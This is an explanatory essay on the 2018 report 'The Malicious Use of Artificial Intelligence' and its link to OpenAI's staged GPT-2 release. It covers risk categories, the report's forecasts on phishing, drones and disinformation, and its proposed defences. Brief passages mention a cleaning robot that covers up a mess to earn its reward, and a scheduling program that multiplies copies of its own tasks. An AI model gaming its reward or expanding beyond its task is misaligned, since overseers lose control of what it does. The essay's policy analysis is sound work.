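# The 2018 "Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" report and the staged release of GPT-2

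## AI-risk research before the report, and the 2017 Oxford workshop

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, is a 100-page report on how criminals, terrorists and governments could use artificial intelligence (AI) to attack people. Its 26 authors worked at 14 institutions, some of which exist to study threats to humanity's survival. In February 2019, OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that employed some of those authors, announced GPT-2, a program that writes text. OpenAI at first withheld the full version because people might misuse it, then released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had asked AI researchers to consider who could do harm with their work after its publication, and OpenAI acted on that question. Brundage, who had joined OpenAI by then, conceded on the day of the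 announcement that researchers had held back models and code before. He said in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, that OpenAI was new in explicitly giving misuse as its reason and explaining the decision in public.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use, or misuse, loosely, as any use of AI intended to compromise the security of a person, a group or a society. They judged harm from the victim's perspective, so a government that uses AI to hunt down dissidents fits the definition even if it considers its purposes legitimate.

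Three days before OpenAI announced GPT-2, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who had co-written the report, published *Thinking About Risks From AI*, which placed misuse in a wider classification of AI risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) contrasted misuse with accident risk, which is harm from an AI system that does something its developers and users did not intend. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. They argued that many dangers fit neither category, and proposed the term structural risk for harm that comes from the way AI changes incentives and competition, without malice or malfunction. One of their examples was nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to track, a state could lose that confidence and feel pressure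 to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

The categories matter because each suggests a different remedy. Someone who thinks about accidents will want more careful engineers and more robust systems, while a focus on misuse leads to changing a malicious person's motives or access to the tool. Publication affects access because a researcher who posts a capable system online makes it available to everyone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in structural cases, changing any one person's behaviour would barely change the level of risk.

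Real events do not always fit neatly into the categories of accident and misuse. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors when they needed to impress a new chief executive. On this account, the accident had a structural cause. Negligence is also hard to classify, since a company that knowingly releases an unsafe product intends no harm, yet "accident" can sound like an excuse. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter put negligence between accident and misuse, while the AI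 safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The rough distinction is good enough for the events of 2018 and 2019, because the report and OpenAI both focused on deliberate harm.

A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the predictions improve. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its maker's help and can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. For example, fine-tuning on a few thousand restaurant reviews will turn a general model into one that specializes in restaurant reviews. Training a model is expensive, but copying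 its weights is cheap. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Brundage named this as one of the lasting properties of AI that anyone governing it has to deal with. It matters for release decisions because a developer who has put weights online cannot take them back.

Knowledge or technology is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Brundage and colleagues gave the examples of chemicals that can be used in explosives, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology. Scientists and governments had spent decades developing soft norms for these fields, such as review before publication, and hard rules, such as export controls. AI researchers had few such norms or rules and usually published openly. Haydn Belfield, another co-author of the report, wrote in *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* that researchers post most machine-learning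 papers free online by default and often post the code or the trained system as well, that newcomers can learn from free courses, and that anyone can rent the necessary computers by the hour. Belfield credited this openness with scientific advances and cheaper goods, but it also let attackers learn as quickly as students.

### What long-term AI research was about before 2017

People concerned about AI's long-term effects had mostly worried about accidents. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to do good with their work, later summarised the view of Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the report, that the argument for AI mattering to the long-term future had often started from the difficulty of designing systems one can be confident in.

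Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave this worry its vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book is mainly about the control problem, which is how to make a highly capable AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Bostrom opens with a fable, which SF Magazine's *The Malicious Use of AI* retells. A flock of sparrows sets out to find an owl's egg so that it can raise an owl as a servant. A few doubters stay behind to work out how to tame an owl, and they fear that the flock will return with an egg before they have an answer. The sparrows intend no harm, and the danger comes entirely from what the owl may do.

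*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, applied the same concern to systems that engineers could build and test. The paper was about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. They asked how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter, or from earning its reward by covering up a mess. In a lecture at Cambridge, *Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2018), Avin gave another example in which nobody intends harm. A technology company trains a program to distribute computing jobs among its machines and rewards it for finishing high-priority jobs fast. The program does well in tests. Some months after the launch, an engineer changes one setting so that the program's own capacity can grow with demand. This starts a feedback loop in which the program creates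 more and more copies of its own tasks, all at very high priority.

Specialists in cybersecurity, terrorism, drones and autonomous weapons already studied deliberate harm. American officials had raised the misuse of AI at a congressional hearing and in a Department of Homeland Security report. In 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan published a study of AI and US national security. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that it covered similar topics to their own report, but said that a comprehensive treatment of AI and malicious intent was still missing. That seems a fair description of the literature they cite, though authors often make such claims about their own work.

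Researchers concerned with the long term were already debating openness, but for a different reason. In a 2017 paper on the strategic implications of openness in AI development, Bostrom considered several things a developer might share, including source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques and goals. He thought more openness would probably do good in the short term but was less sure about the long term. If everyone shares code and results, the leading developers stay close together, and one with a narrow lead cannot adopt a safety measure that takes time or reduces performance without risking that lead. He was much less worried about openness on safety techniques and goals. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's later terms, the risk he focused on was structural, because it came from a race among developers who might all mean well.

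OpenAI had started from the opposite position. When its founders announced it as a non-profit in December 2015, they said they wanted AI spread as broadly and evenly as possible, and that they would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code and would share any patents with the world. They reasoned that wide distribution guards against a single owner controlling a very powerful technology. But it also gives the technology to people who want to do harm. How much that matters depends on whether the worst damage would come from one powerful holder or from many small ones, a question the founders did not settle in their announcement.

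Brundage thought that AI policy research was at an early stage, and in a June 2017 interview, *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), he compared it with AI safety a few years before. *Superintelligence* had given safety researchers a problem and a vocabulary, and concrete research agendas had followed only later. Policy researchers, he said, had high-level principles, such as those from that year's conference at Asilomar in California, but nothing "super actionable". He thought the field should move on to concrete proposals next.

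### Two days in Oxford and a year of drafting

The report began with a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute chaired it with Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute that studies risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence helped to organise it. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Bad actors and AI*, the organisers invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement, and asked them to consider automated hacking, targeted propaganda, autonomous weapons, and the political difficulties of owning and regulating advanced AI.

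Brundage and colleagues describe the workshop's format in an appendix. Specialists opened the first day with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, emphasizing risks that few people had explored. In the afternoon, participants split into groups to discuss areas of security and possible attacks, and then defences. On the second day, a smaller group met to decide what the workshop should lead to. They agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable, so that the authors would know where to concentrate.

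The appendix does not give a tally of that vote or list who took part in it. The meeting also ran under Chatham House rules, which let participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the priorities were nearly unanimous or narrowly chosen, or whether the computer-security people and the AI people voted differently. In Y Combinator's *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018), a podcast recorded after the report was published, Brundage said the participants gave their "best guesses of what's possible" and then ranked the risks. He compared his field unfavourably with climate science, where researchers build explicit models and attach levels of confidence to their statements. In AI, he said, the best anyone had come up with was to survey some experts.

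The list of participants has 36 names. Ten gave one of the two existential-risk institutes as their first affiliation. Seven worked for companies or laboratories that did AI research: three at DeepMind, two at OpenAI, and one each at Google and Microsoft Research. The rest included the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, several scholars of law and war, a venture capitalist and a specialist in biological risk. Nobody on the list gave a police force or an intelligence service as an employer.

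Brundage, Avin and some of the others then wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended and to other experts. This took most of a year. When Brundage spoke to Wiblin in June 2017, he was "still trying to think through" which attackers deserved the most concern. States and large companies have the most skill and money, but democratic governments answer to citizens and companies to their stakeholders, while a rogue individual answers to nobody. He expected the least skilled people to be able to do steadily more as AI tools spread.

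By November Avin was presenting the findings at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. The organisers posted his talk as *Near-term AI security risks, and what to do about them* (EA Global, 2017). During the drafting, people began using AI to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Brundage told Y Combinator that the authors had already discussed fake video in general terms, and they added the new case. The report came out on 20 February 2018, exactly a year after the workshop closed.

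### Who signed it

Sixteen of the report's 26 authors appear on the workshop's list of participants. The ten who do not include both authors from a computer-security company. Twenty of the 36 participants were not authors. Brundage and colleagues cautioned that participants did not necessarily endorse every finding, and also recorded many disagreements among the co-authors.

Sorting the authors by the first affiliation that the report gives for each produces this count:

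| Institution | Authors | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Humanity Institute (existential risk) | Brundage, Garfinkel, Dafoe, Flynn, Farquhar, Lyle, Evans | 7 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Beard, Belfield | 4 |
| OpenAI (AI laboratory) | Clark, Page, Amodei | 3 |
| Endgame (computer security) | Filar, Anderson | 2 |
| Center for a New American Security (defence policy) | Scharre, Allen | 2 |
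| Electronic Frontier Foundation (civil liberties) | Eckersley | 1 |
| Open Philanthropy (grant-making) | Toner | 1 |
| Universities | Zeitzoff, Roff, Steinhardt, Crootof, Bryson, Yampolskiy | 6 |

Eleven of the 26 authors, or 42 per cent, came from institutes for the study of existential risk. That figure probably understates the long-term community's presence, because Open Philanthropy was a major funder of work on existential risk, and two of the six university authors, Jacob Steinhardt and Roman Yampolskiy, had written on AI safety. Steinhardt and Amodei had both worked on *Concrete Problems*. Influence was also uneven, since the authors are listed in order of contribution and the first four came from the two institutes, from OpenAI and from Open Philanthropy. Some of the money came from the Future of Life Institute, which had been funding AI safety research since 2015 with a donation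 from Elon Musk. The other 15 authors worked elsewhere, and several had been writing about attacks and weapons for their own reasons. Hyrum Anderson and Bobby Filar of Endgame had studied how malware can evade detectors that rely on machine learning, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security had written on the operational risks of autonomous weapons.

### The reasons the authors gave

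In public, the authors mostly gave reasons that any security researcher might give. Jack Clark of OpenAI argued in his newsletter, *Import AI #83* (2018), that people have misused nearly every important technology, including axes, electricity and laboratory benches, and that AI is too useful to be an exception. Clark, Michael Page and Amodei wrote in OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) that AI lowers the cost of many existing attacks, creates new ones and makes attackers harder to identify. They added that OpenAI had spent two years settling its internal policies and now wanted to involve a wider public. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed the Cambridge centre, stressed timing. He said in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* that hype about AI had outrun the facts for decades but no longer did, and that the report was about the next five to ten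 years.

Avin came closest to explaining why institutes that study existential risk took an interest in phishing emails. The slides for his March 2018 lecture begin with a grid that divides AI risk into accidents and malicious use, and each of these into near term and long term. The grid puts *Superintelligence* under long-term accidents, *Concrete Problems* and a later paper of the same kind under near-term accidents, and the new report under near-term malicious use. The cell for long-term malicious use contains only a sad face, although a later slide lists race dynamics, the distribution of power and ubiquitous surveillance, which would belong there. Most likely, he knew of no standard work to put in that cell and saw the report as filling one of two gaps in a literature that had concentrated on accidents.

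Brundage said more about the long term. While drafting the report, he told Wiblin that he tried to choose problems that span different time horizons. Security was one, since AI already helped detect cyber threats and one could ask how such uses might grow into something more extreme. Two months after publication, he told Y Combinator that existential risk was "a major motivation for a lot of our work" at the Future of Humanity Institute, though not all of it. He explained that many people there reasoned from expected value. If the end of humanity would destroy everything valuable the future could hold, lowering its probability by even a tenth of a percentage point is worth a great deal, however distant the danger.

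That argument is a reason to work on existential risk, but not by itself a reason to work on near-term misuse, which by the authors' own account mostly threatens to produce crime, repression and political manipulation. In the same interview, Brundage gave a reason to connect the two. He said that solving nearer problems might set a good precedent for later ones, build a community of practice, and create links with policymakers and expertise inside governments. By February 2019 he was firmer, telling 80,000 Hours that the division between short-term and long-term concerns was "super overblown" because both plausibly involved the same laboratories, the same governments and some of the same policy steps, including publication norms.

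The two institutes may have convened the workshop as practice for governing much more powerful systems, but this is an inference. It fits their mission, the source of some of the funding, and the appearance of "advanced AI systems" on the workshop's agenda. However, Brundage made his remarks about precedent as general observations on AI policy, not as the reason for the workshop or the report. No such motive is needed to explain why authors from Endgame, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for a New American Security took part, since they already worked on hacking, surveillance and autonomous weapons.

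## What the 2018 report predicted, and how it reasoned

Brundage and 25 co-authors considered only deliberate attacks, whether the attacker uses an AI system or breaks into one. They covered technology that already existed, at least as a laboratory demonstration, or that they thought plausible within five years. They concentrated on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve at a task through experience.

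Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, took the five-year limit as a reason for urgency. But the limit was loose. The University of Cambridge announced the report as a warning about the coming decade, and its chapter on attack and defence deals with a period that starts about five years out. Either 2023 or 2028 is therefore a reasonable deadline for scoring the forecasts.

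*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* left out unintended harms, such as biased algorithms, and indirect ones, such as mass unemployment. It also omitted what Zwetsloot and Dafoe would later call structural risks, such as developers cutting corners on safety to beat one another, or wars escalating out of control as autonomous weapons get faster. Brundage and colleagues called the omitted risks "real, important, and urgent" but did not rank them against deliberate attacks. Some people at the Oxford workshop would have ranked them higher. According to an appendix passage about companies that offer AI as an online service, some participants considered the concentration of power to be the biggest threat from AI.

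### Six properties of AI

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" based its predictions on six properties of AI that bear on security and how each would help an attacker. It could not extrapolate from earlier AI attacks because its authors knew of none.

The report began with recent progress in AI. In about five years, the best programs for labelling photographs had gone from roughly 70 per cent correct to 98 per cent, against 95 per cent for people. Computer-generated faces had gone from crude to nearly photographic. The report warned against expecting such rapid progress everywhere. Much of robotics had moved far more slowly, and researchers often study a task because it is tractable, so the best-known tasks overstate progress in general. The report predicted the fastest progress where a program can practise in an accurate simulation, gets quick feedback, has plenty of human examples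 to learn from, or does not need common sense.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" argued that AI is dual-use, as human intelligence is, because some tasks that require intelligence are benign and others are not. A program that searches software for flaws, for example, helps both people who repair them and people who exploit them. The report said that researchers might not be able to avoid this simply by choosing harmless projects, since even basic research into how AI works can be used for good or harm.

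AI systems are also often efficient and scalable. The authors called a system efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could. They called it scalable if more computing power, or more copies of the system, would let it do the task many more times. A face recognition system is both, because once trained it can watch many camera feeds for much less than the wages of human analysts. The definition of efficiency leaves out training, and people still had a large advantage there because they need far less data to learn most tasks.

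According to "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", AI had already exceeded human performance in chess and Go, and there was no reason in principle why human ability should be the ceiling in other tasks. AI can also increase an attacker's anonymity and psychological distance from the victim. An assassin with a handgun has to be present and look at the target, while someone who sends an autonomous weapon does neither. AI can also spread quickly. Powerful computers and drones cost money, but software and scientific findings are easy to get, and researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks of publication.

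The sixth property is that AI systems have vulnerabilities that nobody knew how to fix in 2018. An attacker can tamper with the data a system learns from (data poisoning), craft an input that the system will misread (an adversarial example), or exploit a badly specified goal. These weaknesses differ from ordinary software bugs, and a system that outperforms people at a task may still fail at it in ways that no person would.

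### From the properties to three changes

Brundage and colleagues concluded that, unless people developed adequate defences, progress in AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and alter the typical character of attacks. They derived each change from particular properties:

| Predicted change | Properties behind it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing threats expand | Efficiency and scalability; rapid diffusion; anonymity and distance | Personalised fraud aimed at far more people |
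| New threats appear | Performance above human level; unsolved vulnerabilities | Convincing imitations of a person's voice |
| Attacks become more effective | Efficiency and scalability; performance above human level | Tailored messages in place of generic ones |
| Attacks become more finely targeted | Efficiency and scalability | Propaganda for the people most open to it |
| Attacks become harder to attribute | Anonymity | An autonomous weapon in place of a gunman |
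| Attacks more often exploit AI systems | Unsolved vulnerabilities | An altered road sign that a self-driving car misreads |

The table omits dual use because the report does not derive any one change from it. All the changes depend on it, since none of the other properties would help an attacker if AI could only be used for good.

The argument for expansion is mostly about cost. If a cheap system replaces skilled labour, more people can afford an attack, those who already could can attack more often, and more targets become worth attacking. "Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also makes a weaker, psychological argument. It points out that military drone operators, who still watch their targets and pull the trigger, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. It argues that if a machine did the watching too, attackers would feel less empathy and expect less trauma, and might be more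 willing to attack. That is plausible, but evidence that soldiers suffer after killing from a distance does not show how many would-be criminals or terrorists hold back because they would have to see their victims.

The report predicted that AI would create new threats by doing tasks that are impractical for people. Few people can imitate another person's voice convincingly, but companies were already selling software that learned to do it. Without AI, no team of people could steer every drone in a large swarm. AI systems are also new targets themselves. If many robots are controlled by one central computer or run identical software, a single attack can make them all fail together. The report's worst case was an attack on the server controlling a fleet of autonomous weapons, which might then fire on civilians or on their own side.

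This reasoning gives a direction for each change but not a size or a probability. The report also includes a chapter of short fictional scenarios, with the caveat that these are not definitive forecasts, since some might prove impossible within five years or might not happen. That was a fair way to treat such an uncertain subject, but it makes the predictions hard to refute.

### Why cheap personalisation creates new targets

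The clearest example in the report is phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trustworthy sender to get money or information. Most phishing messages are generic. Spear phishing works better because each message is tailored to its recipient, but someone has to research the recipient and write the message. Attackers therefore have to choose between reaching many people and being convincing.

Brundage and colleagues cited Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research for this trade-off. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley set out to explain why only a small fraction of the internet's nearly two billion users seemed to come to harm each year, although many neglected basic precautions. He distinguished scalable attacks, which take hardly any more effort to reach more people, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Because scalable attacks reach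 vastly more people, a targeted attacker can compete only by choosing victims who are worth much more than average. Few people are worth that much, so a rational targeted attacker ignores nearly everyone else. In the United States, by Herley's figure, fewer than 2 per cent of people have above-average wealth, because a small number of very rich people pull the average up.

Herley presented the work that year, and Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes him on the logic of the scalable attack: "you attack everyone as often as possible." *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a later Microsoft Research report, gives an example of why personal knowledge does not pay on that scale. The name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

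This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what changes when personalising messages becomes cheap. Suppose an attacker can take $50 from an ordinary victim and $10,000 from a rich executive. A generic message costs a tenth of a cent and fools one recipient in 10,000. A message written by hand takes ten minutes of work, worth $10, and fools one in ten. A program can personalise messages for ten cents each and fool one in twenty. The expected profit on a message is the chance of success times the amount the attacker can take, minus the cost of the message, so an attack is profitable only if that amount is greater than the cost divided by the chance of success.

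| Method | Cost per message | Chance of success | Victim must be worth more than | Expected profit, ordinary person | Expected profit, executive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic | $0.001 | 0.01% | $10 | $0.004 | $1.00 |
| Written by hand | $10 | 10% | $100 | −$5.00 | $990.00 |
| Personalised by a program | $0.10 | 5% | $2 | $2.40 | $499.90 |

Without the program, attackers don't write personal messages to ordinary people, because the cost of labour means each one loses $5 on average. Ordinary people get generic messages instead and mostly ignore them. With the program, the attacker expects to make $2.40 from each personalised message to an ordinary person, 600 times the profit on a generic one. This puts ordinary people at new risk. The executive's risk hardly changes, since an attacker with time to spare still earns more by writing to executives by hand.

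The program does not have to write as well as a person. At ten cents a message, it breaks even when targeting ordinary people if it fools one in 500. Brundage made the general point in the University of Cambridge announcement, asking readers to consider AI capabilities that are "subhuman but nevertheless much more scalable than human labour".

In practice the success rate would fall as people who received convincing fakes every week grew suspicious and email companies adapted their filters. The profit would shrink as more attackers used the method, though in this example the success rate could fall by 96 per cent before ordinary people stopped being worth attacking.

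The report also had some experimental evidence, from a 2016 study on Twitter by Seymour and Tully, two researchers at the security company ZeroFox. In *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, they tested a program that wrote tailored posts containing a tracked link, so that they could count clicks. They reported a success rate between 30 and 66 per cent in tests on 90 users, compared with published rates of 5 to 14 per cent for large-scale generic phishing and 45 per cent for tailored phishing by hand. The saving in labour was even larger. According to Computerworld, writing one spear-phishing email takes five to ten minutes, while the program needed seconds or minutes to produce thousands of posts.

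There is reason for some caution about those click rates. Ninety people is a small sample, the range is wide, and Seymour and Tully did not choose their targets at random. Their comparison figures came from other people's studies, and clicking a link does not by itself mean that anything was stolen. Twitter also made the test easier, because its users were used to broken English. Seymour and Tully described another researcher's earlier program that tried to bait phishers with machine-written emails. It got two responses to 41 messages, a result they attributed to its unnatural English. So in 2016 the quality of the writing still limited where automated phishing could work, and a better text generator would let it work in more places.

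Brundage and colleagues expected automation to let more people attempt spear phishing, including attackers who do not speak the victim's language, and to make attackers less choosy about their targets. They thought the same analysis applied to most kinds of cyberattack, and to any physical or political attack that takes a lot of human labour.

### Digital security

The authors then divided attacks by whether they threaten computer systems, people and infrastructure, or a society's ability to discuss and decide its affairs. For each domain, they described the situation before AI was widely used, the changes they expected, and the points where someone could intervene. The domains overlap, as in the hack of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, which was a digital attack with political effects.

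In 2018 defenders were already using AI widely to filter spam and detect malicious software, but Brundage and colleagues wrote that to their knowledge there was "no publicly documented evidence of AI-based attacks". The public examples were experiments by security researchers who look for weaknesses in order to get them fixed. Brundage and colleagues thought real attacks might have gone unrecognised, because an investigator who finds a phishing email often cannot tell whether a person, a simple script or an AI system produced it. They expected AI attacks soon if they had not happened already. In a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, 62 per cent of respondents expected them within 12 months.

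Attackers and defenders were both short of skilled people. In a survey across eight countries, 82 per cent of decision-makers reported a lack of cybersecurity skills in their organisations, many of which depended on sprawling, poorly maintained old systems. Large attacks also took a lot of work. Russian hackers had sent tailored messages to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department, which probably took a lot of time unless they had already automated some of it. The report's central concern was that AI would ease the attackers' shortage, so that someone with a given amount of skill and money could carry out more and larger attacks. It also predicted that programs would speed up the search for software flaws and learn from experience how to avoid detection, which co-authors from Endgame had shown to be possible in research.

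In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which teams built programs that attacked and defended computers without human help. The winning program then did poorly against human experts, but Brundage and colleagues agreed with the organisers that such systems would improve rapidly.

In one of the report's fictional scenarios, large companies adopt a new AI technique for finding bugs and become safer. A year or two later, criminals use the same technique to build ransomware, which locks people's devices until they pay. Up-to-date computers mostly withstand it, but tens of millions of people with older phones and laptops each have to pay 300 euros.

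Existing defences against digital attacks include users' own habits, laws against hacking, rewards for people who report bugs, and the threat of punishment, but each has limits. Users had remained vulnerable to simple attacks despite years of warnings, and attackers are notoriously hard to identify and therefore to punish. The report described large networks as more promising because they can protect all their users at once. Google can improve one spam filter with data from all its users, and that filter will work better than any those users could build separately. But an attacker who defeats a central system endangers everyone who relies on it. The report also warned that adding AI to a defence could create new weaknesses, because few people had tried to make AI-based defences robust against attackers who expect them.

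### Physical security

The report predicted that autonomous robots would increase the damage that one person or a small group could do, and give them a precision at long range that only countries able to afford cruise missiles used to have. Robots were already spreading quickly. Manufacturers supplied 254,000 industrial robots in 2015, about twice as many as in 2010, and Americans had registered over 670,000 drones by early 2017. People still steered most drones, and groups such as Islamic State and Hamas had already used drones in attacks without any AI.

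"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted a growing gap between physical attacks and defences in the near term. The hardware and software for attacks were getting cheaper and easier to find, while defences such as radar and interception were expensive and installed mainly at airports, military bases and similar sites. Physical attacks can happen on any street, so no one can defend against them from a few data centres, as a technology company can for email users everywhere.

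Brundage was less worried about how soon physical attacks would arrive than the report might suggest. He told Y Combinator that things in the physical world are often harder, because an attacker has to buy real robots, hardware breaks, and perceiving its surroundings is harder for a machine than processing a fixed set of data. The two views are compatible, because physical attacks could arrive later than digital ones and most places could still be undefended against them.

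Governments have more ways to control hardware than software. One company, DJI, had about 70 per cent of the world market for consumer drones, so rules for a few manufacturers could affect most buyers. Shops can restrict sales, governments can require registration, and manufacturers can program drones to stay away from airports. Developed countries also had fairly effective controls on explosives, which someone planning a drone bombing would need. In another of the fictional scenarios, someone uses a common brand of cleaning robot to assassinate a finance minister, and investigators trace the robot to a shop that sold it for cash but cannot trace it to a buyer. Cussins thought this kind of story useful because it suggests a policy, in this case compulsory registration of robots. Arms-control talks at the United Nations might produce norms for states, but the authors did not expect them to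 stop a determined terrorist.

### Political security

By 2018, governments and political groups were already using automated social media accounts, or bots, to spread messages, including during the Syrian civil war and the 2016 US election. People controlled many of these accounts, and the rest relied on very simple automation. Brundage and colleagues thought it unclear how much bots changed people's opinions, though they cited evidence that bots did much to spread false stories.

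In 2018, recorded video was still usually enough to settle a dispute about what had happened. The report predicted that AI would make video weaker evidence. People could fabricate a convincing video of a politician saying something appalling, and a politician who really had said something appalling could dismiss the recording as a fake. The report also predicted machine-written news stories and messages tailored to the people most likely to believe them. Even if the fakes persuaded nobody, general distrust would help political movements that do well when people no longer trust the established media, and authoritarian governments that want to dictate what is true.

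The economics of surveillance closely resemble those of phishing. According to Brundage and colleagues, existing systems could already gather data on most citizens, but many authoritarian governments could not afford to use it efficiently. AI reduces that cost by picking out relevant video clips or the likely leaders of an opposition group for officials to examine. In the report's surveillance scenario, police detain an office worker who has bought supplies for a protest because a prediction system has flagged him, and an officer tells him that he cannot argue with 99.9 per cent accuracy. The report does not explain the flaw in that claim, which is that a system that wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would flag 50,000 people in a country of 50 million.

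As countermeasures, the report discussed tools to detect forgeries, ways to certify that a recording is authentic, encryption, better education, and action by media platforms. None had solved the problem. The platforms seemed the most important, because they control who can post and how fast. When face-swapped pornographic videos spread in late 2017, Reddit and other websites began to suppress them, and the report judged that this probably slowed the spread, at least among less sophisticated users. These measures protect public debate in democracies, but the report had little to offer people whose own government was the attacker, which it called an even more daunting problem.

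### Attack and defence after five years

Most of these predictions describe what attackers would gain if defenders did not adapt. In a separate chapter, Brundage and colleagues considered what would happen once defenders adapted. They looked at a period starting about five years after publication, when both sides would use AI widely but still need people. They thought confident long-term prediction was impossible, so they offered hypotheses.

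The authors expected attackers' capacity for harm to increase significantly if researchers continued to publish as freely as they did in 2018. They also expected developers and regulators to impose more limits as the potential for misuse became obvious, perhaps only after a major attack or scandal. Limits on sharing code would not stop well-funded attackers, who could obtain it through espionage, but could reduce the risk from less capable attackers when combined with other measures.

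Defenders can use cheap automation too, and police may find it cheaper to catch attackers early than to guard every public place against drones. But governments and large companies would protect themselves first, because they have the most to lose and can act on their own. The authors therefore considered the most massive harms, such as an attack on a facility that holds weapons of mass destruction, the least likely. Individuals, small firms and poorer states would have to wait for companies to build protection into the products they already use, and those companies do not always have a reason to. For example, when criminals take a website offline using thousands of badly secured household devices, the website's owner cannot fix the devices.

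"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted that defences would prevail where the solution is visible, needs little new coordination and fits people's existing incentives. Software often meets these conditions. Companies want to find the flaws in their own products, academics win recognition for solving hard security problems, and a single update can repair millions of computers. Manipulation of people does not meet them, and no update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. The report predicted that humans would be much harder to secure than machines. It gave little direct argument for this, but some of the grounds appear elsewhere in the text. Most users remained vulnerable to simple attacks despite years of warnings, and even cybersecurity experts fall for well-targeted phishing.

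Having many employees also makes a company harder to defend. Suppose that a convincing message fools one person in twenty, and that an attacker needs to fool only one of a company's 50 employees. If the employees react independently, the chance that at least one falls for it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. Training that halves each person's error rate reduces this only to 72 per cent. Getting it below 10 per cent would require an error rate of about one in 500. These figures are again invented, but they show why an organisation cannot rely on its staff's vigilance and needs systems that limit the damage from one mistake.

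"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" warned of a steady run of small and medium attacks that nobody could trace or punish, and that would wear away trust within societies and between governments. It also warned that states would weaponise the methods that proved hardest to stop. Any balance between attack and defence would probably be short-lived, because both the technology and the policies would keep changing.

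Brundage and colleagues thought that big technology and media companies might become "technological safe havens of the masses", since these companies have the data and the communication channels to protect their customers. But if people depend on a few companies for their safety, those companies gain power over them. The report's narrow scope mostly excluded this problem. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that data and power would become more concentrated, but did not weigh this against the attacks that such a defence might prevent. A workshop participant who saw concentrated power as the biggest threat from AI could have accepted every forecast in the report and still objected to this form of defence.

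### "Just add your own goals"

The report's conclusion looks beyond the five-year limit for one paragraph. It notes that others have written a great deal about accidents with highly capable AI, citing *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems*, and then applies an idea from Bostrom to misuse. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so that in principle a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. In *Superintelligence* he uses the thesis to warn about accidents, because it means that nobody can count on a very intelligent system to be benevolent.

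For Brundage and colleagues, the same independence meant that a very capable system could serve a malicious person as well as anyone else. If such systems eventually take little expertise to build or run, someone could hack an existing one or develop a new one and give it dangerous goals. They called this a "just add your own goals" property. They thought these systems might cause unprecedented types and scales of damage in some domains, depending on "whose bidding such systems are doing".

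It follows, although the report does not say so, that solving the control problem would not prevent misuse and could make it worse. A powerful system that does not reliably do what its operator wants is dangerous to everyone, including a terrorist who tries to use it. Once developers make it reliable, it will also do what the terrorist wants. The report conceded that AI in 2018 fell well short of this and did not predict when it might arrive. It called for preparation to begin at once and urged researchers and policymakers to learn from fields that had spent longer trying to prevent malicious use.

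## The report's proposals on openness, and how they were received

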